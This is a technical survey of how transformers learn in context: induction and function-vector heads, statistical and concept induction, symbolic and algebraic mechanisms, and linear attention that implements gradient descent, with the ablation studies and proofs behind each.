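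If the vectors have length $D$, this model has $28D^2$ weights. The researchers prove that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the model's size. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the average over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction, so rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. The average update must then also be unchanged by rotation. Very few matrices meet this condition, essentially only multiples of the identity matrix and of one fixed matrix that links the position of an item to that of its label.

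When the researchers trained the model, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does. The second makes the repeated item attend to the label whose record matches it, and the third sends that label to the output. Together they form an induction circuit. When the researchers fixed the other 16 numbers at zero, the circuit formed in nearly the same way, but slightly faster.

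For a model with only these three numbers, they also prove the order in which the parts emerge and how long each takes. The output emerges first. Before the attention heads have learned anything, they return an average of everything in the list, which contains the right label at a strength of about $1/N$. The model improves a little by passing this average on, and it learns to do so in time proportional to $N$.

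The second layer learns the matching next. An untrained first layer also averages over earlier positions, so each label already holds a faint trace of its item. The second layer can learn to match on this trace, but the signal is weak because the trace is faint and attention is still spread over the whole list. The gradient is therefore only about $1/N^2$, and learning the matching takes time proportional to $N^2$. Once the matching works, a sharper trace is immediately useful, so the previous-token head in the first layer forms quickly. The whole circuit therefore takes time proportional to $N^2$, and a list with twice as many pairs needs about four times as long.

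This could explain the abruptness that Olsson and colleagues observed, at least in a toy setting. Each part of the circuit is nearly useless without the others, so learning is very slow until one part works well enough for the next to be useful. Proving the timing requires further assumptions, including that all the vectors are at right angles to each other and that the question always concerns the last pair.

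Differences between the toy task and real text may explain why the quadratic law seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that longer contexts require fewer updates. In the toy task, a longer list contains more distractors but still only one useful match. A longer stretch of real text also contains more repeated pairs and more tokens to learn from at each update, and Aoyama and colleagues think these two effects dominate in language modelling. Muşat and colleagues hypothesise that bursty data might help by bringing related items closer together, which would shorten the effective context.

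### Function-vector heads and few-shot accuracy

Yin and Steinhardt found in their ablations that few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. had independently discovered function vectors, compact records of a task that researchers can extract from a model while it reads worked examples. If the examples are pairs of opposites, the function vector encodes something like "give the opposite".

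To find the heads that produce these vectors, Yin and Steinhardt first recorded each head's average output over many prompts for the same task, $\bar a^{\,t}$. Then they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. Finally, they replaced the output of one head with its recorded average and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ increased:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

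Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. A head scores highly if its output alone helps the model perform a task that the prompt no longer demonstrates. The researchers used 26 tasks to find the heads and 19 different tasks to test them.

They also added up the average outputs of the top 2 per cent of these heads and inserted the resulting vector into the model a third of the way through its layers. In most of the 12 models, this restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling. The prompt no longer contained usable examples, so the ability to do the task must already have been in the weights, and the vector only selected it. This is closer to Chollet's account, in which a "program key" points to a stored program, than to copying.

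Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, but they are hard to study separately. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. Yet a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Ablating the top 20 per cent of heads by induction score will therefore remove many function-vector heads too.

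When Yin and Steinhardt ignored the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy by more than ablating random heads. As they ablated more heads, the drop approached that from ablating function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random ones only when the researchers spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. Accuracy still fell sharply when they ablated function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters. The researchers replaced each ablated head's output with its average, and other methods of ablation gave similar results.

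The choice of measure explains part of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues. As Yin and Steinhardt describe their prompts, the correct answer to the last item doesn't appear in them, so a head that only copies can at most help with the format. Copying does improve token-loss difference, which fits the larger effect of induction heads on that measure. In models below 160 million parameters, however, neither kind of head affected it more than random heads did, which is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' results for small models. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because they ablate heads differently and Yin and Steinhardt spared the heads that scored highly as both kinds.

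Sparing those heads also limits the conclusion, because heads that encode a task may use matching. Training histories suggest a connection between the two kinds of head. In seven Pythia models, whose training snapshots are public, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 (2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept improving throughout training.

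Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, which the model replaces once it learns the more effective mechanism. Or a function-vector head may combine induction with something else, so that its induction score falls as it divides its attention among several functions. The ablations count against the second explanation, because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Ablating a finished model can't answer this, because any help from induction heads would have come earlier, during training.

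### Ablations with conflicting results

Crosbie and Shutova reached the opposite conclusion in a 2024 paper, calling induction heads an essential mechanism for pattern matching in in-context learning. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues report in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) that Crosbie and Shutova ablated the top-scoring induction heads and found significantly worse performance on both language tasks and abstract pattern recognition. According to Yin and Steinhardt, Bansal and colleagues (2023) also found that removing induction heads from a model with 66 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy.

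These results agree with Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, in which ablating induction heads also hurt performance. Yin and Steinhardt disagree about which property of the heads is responsible. They argue that the earlier ablations did not control for the correlation between the two scores, and so may have attributed the effect of function-vector heads to induction heads. The choice of task may also matter, because a copying head can help complete an abstract pattern when the answer is already in the prompt, whereas a task such as finding opposites usually requires recalling a word from the model's weights.

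Pouw and colleagues provide a newer example using SpiritLM, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further trained on a mixture of speech and text tokens. They showed it written sentences with their spoken versions, followed by a new written sentence to speak aloud. A single example clearly improved its performance. When they set the outputs of the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores to zero, about 5 per cent of all heads, performance dropped substantially. Zeroing 50 random heads did little harm.

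About half of the top 50 heads for speech were not among the top 50 for text. Ablating only these speech-specific heads was almost as damaging as ablating the whole group, while ablating the text-specific ones did less damage. So some heads that pass the test for induction work mainly on particular kinds of token. Pouw and colleagues did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, so their experiment doesn't settle the dispute with Yin and Steinhardt. The researchers suspect that speech also favours copying because each speech token covers only 25 milliseconds of sound and the same tokens recur often, but they have not tested this.

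MLP layers matter as well as attention heads. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) ablated the single strongest induction head in each of eight small models and measured how well the model completed copied sequences. Performance fell clearly more than it did for random heads in three of the models, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 models. Ablating the whole MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater harm. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the in-context learning score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. The paper is a single-author preprint that tests small models on an artificial task, and the comparison is uneven because an MLP layer is much larger than one head.

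A large drop in in-context learning performance after ablating a component shows that the model relies on that component, but not what fraction of its in-context learning takes place there. If a computation needs both an attention head and an MLP layer, removing either can destroy it, so the two drops may add up to more than the total. If several heads can do the same job, removing one may change almost nothing because the others compensate.

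## From literal copying to statistics, concepts and variables

If the current token has appeared exactly once before, an induction head has only one token to copy. In longer prompts, earlier occurrences of the token are often followed by different tokens, and sometimes the prompt contains no exact match. Trained models handle many such cases by matching and copying something other than single tokens. They then rely on stored knowledge to widely varying degrees.

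### Counting what came next

Suppose that "fep" came after "blick" twice in a prompt, "dax" came after it once, and the current token is again "blick". All three positions match equally well, so each receives a third of the attention if no other position receives any. The head therefore writes a mixture of two parts "fep" to one part "dax". These proportions match how often each word followed "blick" in the prompt, 2/3 and 1/3, so the copying circuit is now estimating probabilities.

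In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such a circuit. They trained small two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new chain with two or three possible tokens and random probabilities, so the model had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself. The two-layer models came close to the best possible predictions, but a one-layer model did not learn the task. In the two-layer models, the first layer attended one token back, and the second attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The researchers call this circuit a statistical induction head.

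The best prediction is not the raw frequency, because a token that has never followed "blick" in the prompt may still do so. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for token $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{c_j + 1}{N + k}$$

where $c_j$ is how often $j$ has followed the current token, $N$ is the total of these counts and $k$ is the number of possible tokens. With three possible tokens and counts of 2, 1 and 0, the estimates are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The counts come from the prompt, but the one added to each count reflects how the researchers generated the training chains, so the model must hold it in its weights. If one continuation usually dominated in the training chains, the best amount to add would be less than one. According to *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025), Edelman and colleagues did not explore how well the model copes with changes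 in this prior. They also assumed unlimited training data, whereas a model trained on a finite set of chains might memorise them instead.

The head's output must also pass through the final softmax, whose inputs should be log probabilities. Edelman and colleagues note that rescaling the output works well enough in practice. In the example, multiplying the raw frequencies by 2.1 gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 after the softmax, fairly close to the ideal 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

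The models learned this in stages. At first they gave every token the same probability. Then they predicted each token according to how often it had appeared in the prompt, whatever the current token was. After a long plateau, they switched to counting which tokens had followed the current one. The intermediate solution seems to have slowed them down. Models trained on chains in which overall frequencies were useless learned the full solution much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

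A head can also match more than one token. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on small artificial languages. Each language came from a random finite automaton, which moved among 4 to 12 hidden states and emitted a symbol with each move. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the test languages came from automata not used in training.

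In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended one token back. Together they gave every position a record of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to position $j$ from position $i$ if

$$t_{j-1} = t_i \quad\text{and}\quad t_{j-2} = t_{i-1}$$

so that after "blick fep" it looked for whatever had followed "blick fep" before. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head. The ordinary induction head is the version that matches a single token.

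The correct prediction in these languages depends on the automaton's hidden state, so the task can show whether a model infers the automaton or only counts sequences of symbols. The head in layer 5 did not favour symbols that the automaton had emitted from the same state. The researchers also compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of other methods. They used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. The transformer's distance was 0.21 from a model that counts what followed the last two symbols, 0.31 from a standard algorithm for inferring the automaton, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. These figures cover only the first 100 symbols, when there is still little evidence about the language.

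An even closer match, at 0.16, was a small network that received only the frequencies after the last two symbols, after the last symbol and overall, and learned how to weight them. This suggests that, much as in the Markov chain task, the frequencies come from the prompt and the rule for weighting them comes from training. The transformer may do more than count, however, because the researchers could also tell from its internal vectors whether two positions shared a hidden state, and more accurately than for other architectures.

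Both experiments used models trained on the task itself, but there is indirect evidence that such heads also help with ordinary text. When Akyürek and colleagues built fixed n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell by up to 6.7 per cent. Kambhampati's description of language models as n-gram models needs a qualification. An n-gram head does predict from a short window of tokens, but it takes its counts from the prompt, so it can use them for sequences that never occurred in the training text.

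### Inexact matches

The induction heads in the two-layer models compared token embeddings, so they responded mainly to identical tokens. In a deeper model, a head compares vectors that earlier layers have processed. If those layers give "green" and the German "grüner" similar vectors, the head can match the two words. When a prompt contains "green apple" and then a German translation that has reached "grüner", the head can use this match to attend to "apple" and promote "Apfel".

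The softmax lets one head copy mainly from an exact match when there is one and from similar words otherwise. Suppose an exact match scores 8, a similar word 6.4 and unrelated words 0. If four positions hold one similar word and three unrelated words, the similar word receives 99.5 per cent of the attention. If an exact match replaces one of the unrelated words, it receives 83 per cent and the similar word 17 per cent.

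Olsson and colleagues found heads that behave this way in their 13-billion-parameter language model. One was the translation head mentioned earlier, which had a low copying score. As the model processed a sentence, the head's attention moved through the earlier version in another language, jumping around where the word order differed. On the whole, the head contributed to the correct translation.

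Another head matched templates. Each line of the prompt contained two words and a number that showed which of four templates the line followed, such as a month and an animal for "April fish". At "January bird", the head attended mainly to the number after "April fish" and not to the one after "grey bird", although both "January bird" and "grey bird" contain the word "bird". Over a range of similar problems, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct positions. Spreading its attention evenly over all the earlier numbers would have put about 25 per cent there, if the templates were equally common. The head also passed the random-token test, with scores of 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying.

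The template head takes the number from the prompt, which pairs numbers with templates arbitrarily. The knowledge that January and April are both months comes from the model's weights. For translation, the German word must also come from the weights.

These heads are hand-picked, and Olsson and colleagues claim only that these examples make a larger role for induction heads plausible. They could not trace the heads' computation through the weights, but they suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as translating English into English would be a special case of translation. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when it reads the original tokens and more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers.

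### Copying words as units

Similarity between tokens can't fully explain translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. For example, "potatoes" may take two tokens in English, and its French translation four. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models pretrained on text, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for heads that copy whole words.

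Their test uses words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which is split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers gave the model a prompt containing a run of random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same run again. They recorded a head's output at the end of the second run, where "waxwing" should come next. They then inserted this output into another prompt that did not contain "waxwing", supplied the token "w", and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. A head that copies only the next token would have carried "w", which would not have made "ax" more likely. Feucht and colleagues call the heads that pass this test concept induction heads. They used a similar test on random tokens to find ordinary induction heads, which they call token induction heads.

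The two groups had few heads in common. Token induction heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept induction heads tended to attend to the last token of the next word, where models usually gather the meaning of the whole word. As a control, the researchers checked whether any heads carried several random tokens ahead. Some did, but their largest effects were at most a third of those for real words.

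Ablation further separated the two groups of heads. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and had them list the same words again, or their English translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama 2 7B, ablating concept induction heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on copying. Ablating token induction heads left the model unable to copy nonsense tokens but did not impair the other tasks. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either group of heads can do it. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating token induction heads also impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers have no good explanation, but note that Pythia had much less training than the other models and may not have separated the two functions.

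With 32 of its token induction heads ablated, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it would normally copy exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped "not without pleasure". Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop in an equivalent form, but the other models' rewritten code was wrong.

To find out what concept induction heads carry, the researchers transferred the outputs of the top 80 such heads from one translation prompt to another. The first prompt asked for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child", and the second asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. After the transfer, Llama 2 tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". When the researchers instead transferred the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English.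 The concept heads therefore determined the meaning of the output word, and the function-vector heads its language.

The Chinese word for "child" appeared in neither prompt, so it must have come from the weights. Because the heads carry a meaning that the model can express in several languages, the model needs a stored link between each meaning and its word in each language, rather than a separate dictionary for each pair of languages. If the model were asked to translate "blick" into Chinese, a concept head might still transport some record of the word, but the model would have no Chinese word to retrieve. If the prompt had already paired "blick" with a Chinese word, a token induction head could copy that word without representing its meaning. Translation as a whole is therefore not content-independent, even though the same heads can transport many different meanings.

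### Matching roles instead of words

Some patterns depend only on how the words in a prompt relate to each other. In the lines "blick fep blick" and "dax wug dax", the third word repeats the first, so if the next line begins "zop mip", its third word should be "zop". A token induction head has no earlier "mip" to match, and similarity of meaning does not help because the words are invented.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a circuit for such rules in Llama 3 70B, a model pretrained on text. It has three stages:

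1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into abstract variables according to the relations between them. In the example, "blick" and "dax" would become A, and "fep" and "wug" would become B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads complete the sequence of variables. Since A B was followed by A in the earlier lines, they predict A.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that A stands for in the current line, which is "zop".

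The middle stage is still induction, but it works on variables. Feucht and colleagues equate these symbolic induction heads with function-vector heads. If this is right, some heads encode a task by matching a pattern of roles. That would help explain Yin and Steinhardt's finding that many function-vector heads began as induction heads.

The prompt and the weights also contribute different things than they do in translation. The prompt supplies the words and shows which rule applies, while the weights supply the ability to detect that two words are the same, assign them a role and find the word in that role later. The model doesn't need to know what "zop" means, but it must be able to tell "zop" apart from the other words, as in ordinary induction.

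Training data affect whether a model learns such a circuit. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports on networks trained from scratch on a task similar to Yang and colleagues'. Networks trained with a small vocabulary and few rules first relied on simple token statistics, then developed symbolic mechanisms with further training. These mechanisms emerged without a bias towards them built into the architecture.

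### Algebra with letters that change meaning

In a pretrained model, it is hard to separate what a token means in the prompt from what it meant in training. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed fixed meanings. They trained a four-layer transformer on products in finite groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set, such as the hours on a clock under addition. For each training sequence, the researchers randomly assigned the groups' elements to 16 letters, so a letter that stood for zero in one sequence could stand for five in the next.

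For example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for 1, 2 and 0 on a three-hour clock. The prompt might contain "aa = b" (1 + 1 = 2) and "ac = a" (1 + 0 = 1), followed by "ab =". The answer is $c$, because 1 + 2 wraps around to 0. A solver can find it without knowing which numbers the letters stand for. In a group, combining $a$ with different elements always gives different results. Combining $a$ with $a$ and with $c$ already gives $b$ and $a$, so combining it with $b$ must give $c$. Todd and colleagues call this closure-based cancellation.

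An induction head can solve many of the training problems because the same product often appears earlier. At 200 facts per sequence, the model could copy about 90 per cent of the answers. The researchers therefore tested it on products that had not appeared in either order. Accuracy on these was low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly perfect for long sequences. To find out how the model solved them, they constructed problems for five possible methods:

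| Method | How it answers "ab =" | Accuracy with 50 facts | Accuracy with 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | "ab = c" appeared earlier | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | "ba = c" appeared earlier | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | "db = d" shows that $b$ changes nothing, so the answer is $a$ | 99% | 100% |
| Closure-based cancellation | Other products rule out every letter but one | 97% | 92% |
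| Associative composition | "de = b", "ad = f" and "fe = c" combine to give $c$ | 60.2% | 56.5% |

A single head in the last layer did most of the copying. When the researchers took its output from a prompt with a copyable answer and inserted it into a prompt without one, the probability of the copyable answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. For products in reverse order, the same head had an effect of 0.48. More than 97 per cent of the time, it promoted the letter it attended to, including when that letter was wrong, as it can be in groups where order matters. When the researchers inserted a false copy of a product next to the true one, the head promoted both answers.

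The model combines two operations to recognise the identity (the element that changes nothing, like zero in addition). One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of whichever letter the earlier facts show to be the identity. The researchers could induce part of this behaviour by shifting the internal vectors for an ordinary question towards those for identity questions, which made the model give the question's two letters nearly equal scores. When they also added a false fact that made one of the letters look like the identity, the model favoured the other.

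For cancellation, Todd and colleagues looked inside the model for the set of letters that belong to the same group and the set that earlier products rule out. They fitted a 16-dimensional part of the last attention layer's output so that transferring it between prompts would transfer the first set. In 99.8 per cent of cases, the model then gave the answer expected from combining the new group with the old exclusions. This shows that the information is there and affects the answer, but because they had optimised this part for that outcome, the figure may overstate how neatly the model separates that information. A similar procedure worked for the excluded letters.

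These results bear on whether all in-context learning is a loose form of copying. Todd and colleagues argue that identity recognition and cancellation are different in kind from copying, because they operate on relations that the model works out from the prompt. Cancellation is the clearer case because, in the three-hour example, no earlier match has $c$ as its answer, so the model has to reach $c$ by ruling out the alternatives. Attention heads still move the necessary information, and other researchers had already found heads that lower the scores of particular tokens, but no head finds the answer and copies it.

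The experiment shows that binding a letter to a role requires no stored fact about that letter, whereas translating a word requires a stored equivalent. It tests what a transformer can learn when fixed meanings are useless, and a model pretrained on text may rely on other methods. It also doesn't test tokens that are new to the model, since all 16 letters appeared throughout training.

The weights still have to supply the laws of algebra. The model was nearly perfect on eight-element groups it had not seen in training, which obey the same laws. It did worse on quasigroups, where cancellation is valid but there may be no identity and associativity may fail. There it was most accurate on problems that cancellation can solve. Performance collapsed on magmas, which need not obey any of these laws, as it would for any method, because the known products give no information about the missing ones.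 Surprisingly, the model did well on semigroups, which are guaranteed only to be associative, although associativity was the law it had learned least well. Its methods don't depend on what the letters mean, but most of them work only where the laws it learned in training hold.

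## How attention can carry out gradient descent on examples in the prompt

In the algebra task, the model chose every answer from 16 letters. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, studied a task whose answer is a number that may not appear in the prompt. They asked whether a model can learn a new task from examples in the prompt or can only retrieve one it learned in training. Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text, so they trained transformers from scratch on mathematical functions.

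### Learning linear functions from a prompt

Each prompt contained a series of inputs $x_i$, each followed by its output $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and ended with a new input. (In this section, $x_i$ is an input in the prompt, not a residual vector.) Each input and the weight vector $w$ were lists of 20 random numbers. A new $w$ was drawn for every prompt and never shown to the model. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and its training used 32 million different weight vectors.

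Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples, recovers $w$ exactly from 20 or more examples. On new functions, the model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with an error of 1 for always answering zero. With fewer than 20 examples, many weight vectors fit equally well, and the model's predictions were close to those of the shortest one, which is the conventional least-squares solution. Averaging the outputs of the most similar inputs gave far larger errors.

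Memorised weight vectors cannot explain this accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of the 32 million training vectors would give an error of about 0.2 on a new function. A model trained on only 10,000 vectors did almost as well as the original, although the best of those 10,000 would give an error of about 0.5. A model trained on 1,000 vectors still learned from its prompt, but was less accurate.

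They also changed the prompts in ways the model had not met in training:

| Change to the prompt | Error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs come from a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.00057 |
| Example inputs share one pattern of plus and minus signs, but the new input does not | 0.004 |
| Weights three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs half as large | 0.013 |
| Inputs twice as large | 0.043 |
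| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

Least squares would make no error in any of these cases. The model's low error with mismatched signs is further evidence that it does not search for similar examples, because the new input then lies far from all of them. But rescaling the inputs badly disrupts the model, even though it makes the problem no harder for least squares. Its error also stopped falling after about 10 examples when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. The model therefore approximates least squares for inputs like those in training, and for some others, but does not compute it in general.

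Garg and colleagues also trained models on other kinds of function. On decision trees with four levels, the model's error after 100 examples was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the sign of each input, which is all that these trees depend on. Some of the transformer's remaining advantage probably comes from its training on other trees of the same kind.

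### One gradient step in one attention layer

These results show how accurate the predictions are, but not how the model computes them. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism. Gradient descent is the method that usually trains neural networks. It starts with some weights, works out in which direction the loss falls fastest, and moves the weights a small step that way. For a linear function, the squared loss on the examples is

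$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

and its gradient is $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. If the weights start at zero, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the new input is then

$$w \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

The right-hand side has the form of an attention head without the softmax. The dot product $x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ compares a key with a query, and $y_i$ is the value that the head reads from position $i$. Attention without a softmax is called linear attention, and one layer of it can compute this sum exactly.

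von Oswald and colleagues wrote out the matrices. The token for each example holds $x_i$ and $y_i$ side by side, and the query token holds $x_{\text{query}}$ and a zero. The query and key matrices keep only the input part of each token. The value matrix keeps only the output part and flips its sign, and the output matrix multiplies the result by $\eta$. (Their loss is an average over the $N$ examples, so their multiplier is $\eta/N$.) The layer adds the result to the zero in the query token, and the model flips the sign back when it reads out the prediction.

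For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1. Both pairs fit $y = 2x$, so the true answer is 6. Starting from $w = 0$, the gradient is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10, so one step moves the weight to 1.0 and the prediction to 3.0. The attention layer multiplies the new input by each example input, which gives 3 and 6, and then computes 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.0. It reaches the same prediction without computing the weight, because it does the same multiplications in a different order.

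A second gradient step starts from a weight of 1.0. The predictions for the two examples are now 1 and 2, which are too low by 1 and 2. The gradient is −(1×1 + 2×2) = −5, so the weight rises to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

A second attention layer reproduces this step because the first layer also updates the example tokens. It subtracts from each example's output the current prediction for that example, so the next layer works on the errors that remain:

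| After layer | Output part of (1, 2) | Output part of (2, 4) | Weight after the same number of gradient steps | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

In this example, each layer halves the error. With a learning rate of 0.2, a single step would give exactly 6, and with a rate above 0.4, each step would overshoot by more than the last. The learning rate is part of the layer's weights, so training has to find a value that suits the prompts the model will receive.

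von Oswald and colleagues suggest that an induction head can be seen as a special case of this mechanism. Let each example consist of a token as the input and the token that followed it as the output. The prompt "blick fep dax blick" then contains the pairs (blick, fep), (fep, dax) and (dax, blick), and the query is "blick". If the embeddings of different tokens are at right angles, the dot product is zero for every pair except (blick, fep), and the layer outputs a multiple of "fep". If "blick" had occurred several times, the layer would add up everything that had followed it, much as a statistical induction head does. Both mechanisms compare the query with the inputs in the prompt and return a weighted sum of what went with them. Regression differs in that the inputs can match to any degree, including negatively, and that later layers correct the errors of earlier ones.

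Linear functions alone would explain little of what language models do, but an MLP layer can transform the inputs before the attention layer acts, so that the gradient step fits a linear function of nonlinear features. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a model to predict values of sine waves with random heights and offsets from 10 points on each wave. Its predictions were very similar to those of a network whose last layer had taken one gradient step on the same 10 points.

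### What training finds

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. The claims that training finds them and that any particular trained network works this way each need separate evidence.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights minimise the training loss of one linear attention layer. They assumed that the prompts contain noise-free linear functions with normally distributed inputs and weights. The best layer takes one step of gradient descent, but with a preconditioner, a matrix that sets a different step size for each direction of the input. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, the best step size with $n$ examples, for a loss averaged over the examples, is

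$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, explain why a plain gradient step is not enough. With many examples and a learning rate of 1, the step multiplies each component of $w$ by the variance of the inputs in that direction, so a variance of 4 makes the estimate four times too large. Dividing by the variance corrects this. The second term in the formula makes the steps smaller when there are few examples, because their sum is then a less reliable guide to $w$.

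If all $d$ variances are 1, the step size is $n/(n+d+1)$ and the remaining error is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, one optimal step leaves an error of about 0.34. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model had an error of 0.0006 in the same setting, so it must do much more than take one such step.

Ahn and colleagues found the minimum, and Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches it. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, unlimited data and suitable random starting weights. According to Ahn and colleagues, Mahankali and colleagues (2023) also characterised the minimum for one layer, under a different data distribution. Such a layer can do no better than a single gradient step, according to the title of their paper.

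The theory is weaker for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues proved that a model with $L$ layers takes $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent if most entries of its weight matrices are fixed at zero or one. They also showed that the weights that produce such steps, with preconditioners matched to the data, are a critical point of the training loss, where its slope is zero. Training can stop at a critical point that isn't the best solution. They identified the minimum for two layers, but only under further restrictions on the weights. When they trained three-layer models, the weights approached the predicted form and the loss came close to zero, which suggests that the critical point may be the minimum.

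The one-layer solution also has a weakness, because its preconditioner is fixed in the weights and matched to the training inputs. If the inputs in a long prompt are three times as large as in training, their variances are nine times as large, and the predictions come out about nine times too big. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single linear layer fails under such shifts even if its training prompts had many different input distributions. In their experiments, larger transformers with softmax and MLP layers did better, especially after training on such varied prompts.

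A linear attention layer is therefore content-independent only in that it handles any weight vector $w$, including ones that never occurred in training. It still stores information about how the inputs usually vary.

### Which algorithm a trained network uses

von Oswald and colleagues compared trained networks with their construction. They trained a single linear attention layer on functions of 10 inputs, with 10 examples per prompt, and measured its agreement with one gradient step on 10,000 new tasks. The two made nearly the same predictions, and those predictions responded in nearly the same way to small changes in the query.

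Similar predictions could still come from different computations, so the researchers also compared the weights. Multiplying one weight matrix by a number and dividing another by it leaves a linear attention layer's output unchanged. After correcting for this, they found that the trained matrices closely resembled the constructed ones. A layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss as both, and all three layers got worse in the same way when the inputs were rescaled. The researchers also applied the trained layer up to 50 times in a row, although it had been trained for a single use. Both the repeated layer and gradient descent soon diverged at the original step size, but with steps a quarter smaller, the loss kept falling for both.

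This is strong evidence for one layer of linear attention. Deeper models generally outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps, even with well-chosen learning rates. A variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++ described them better. In GD++, each layer also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_i x_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

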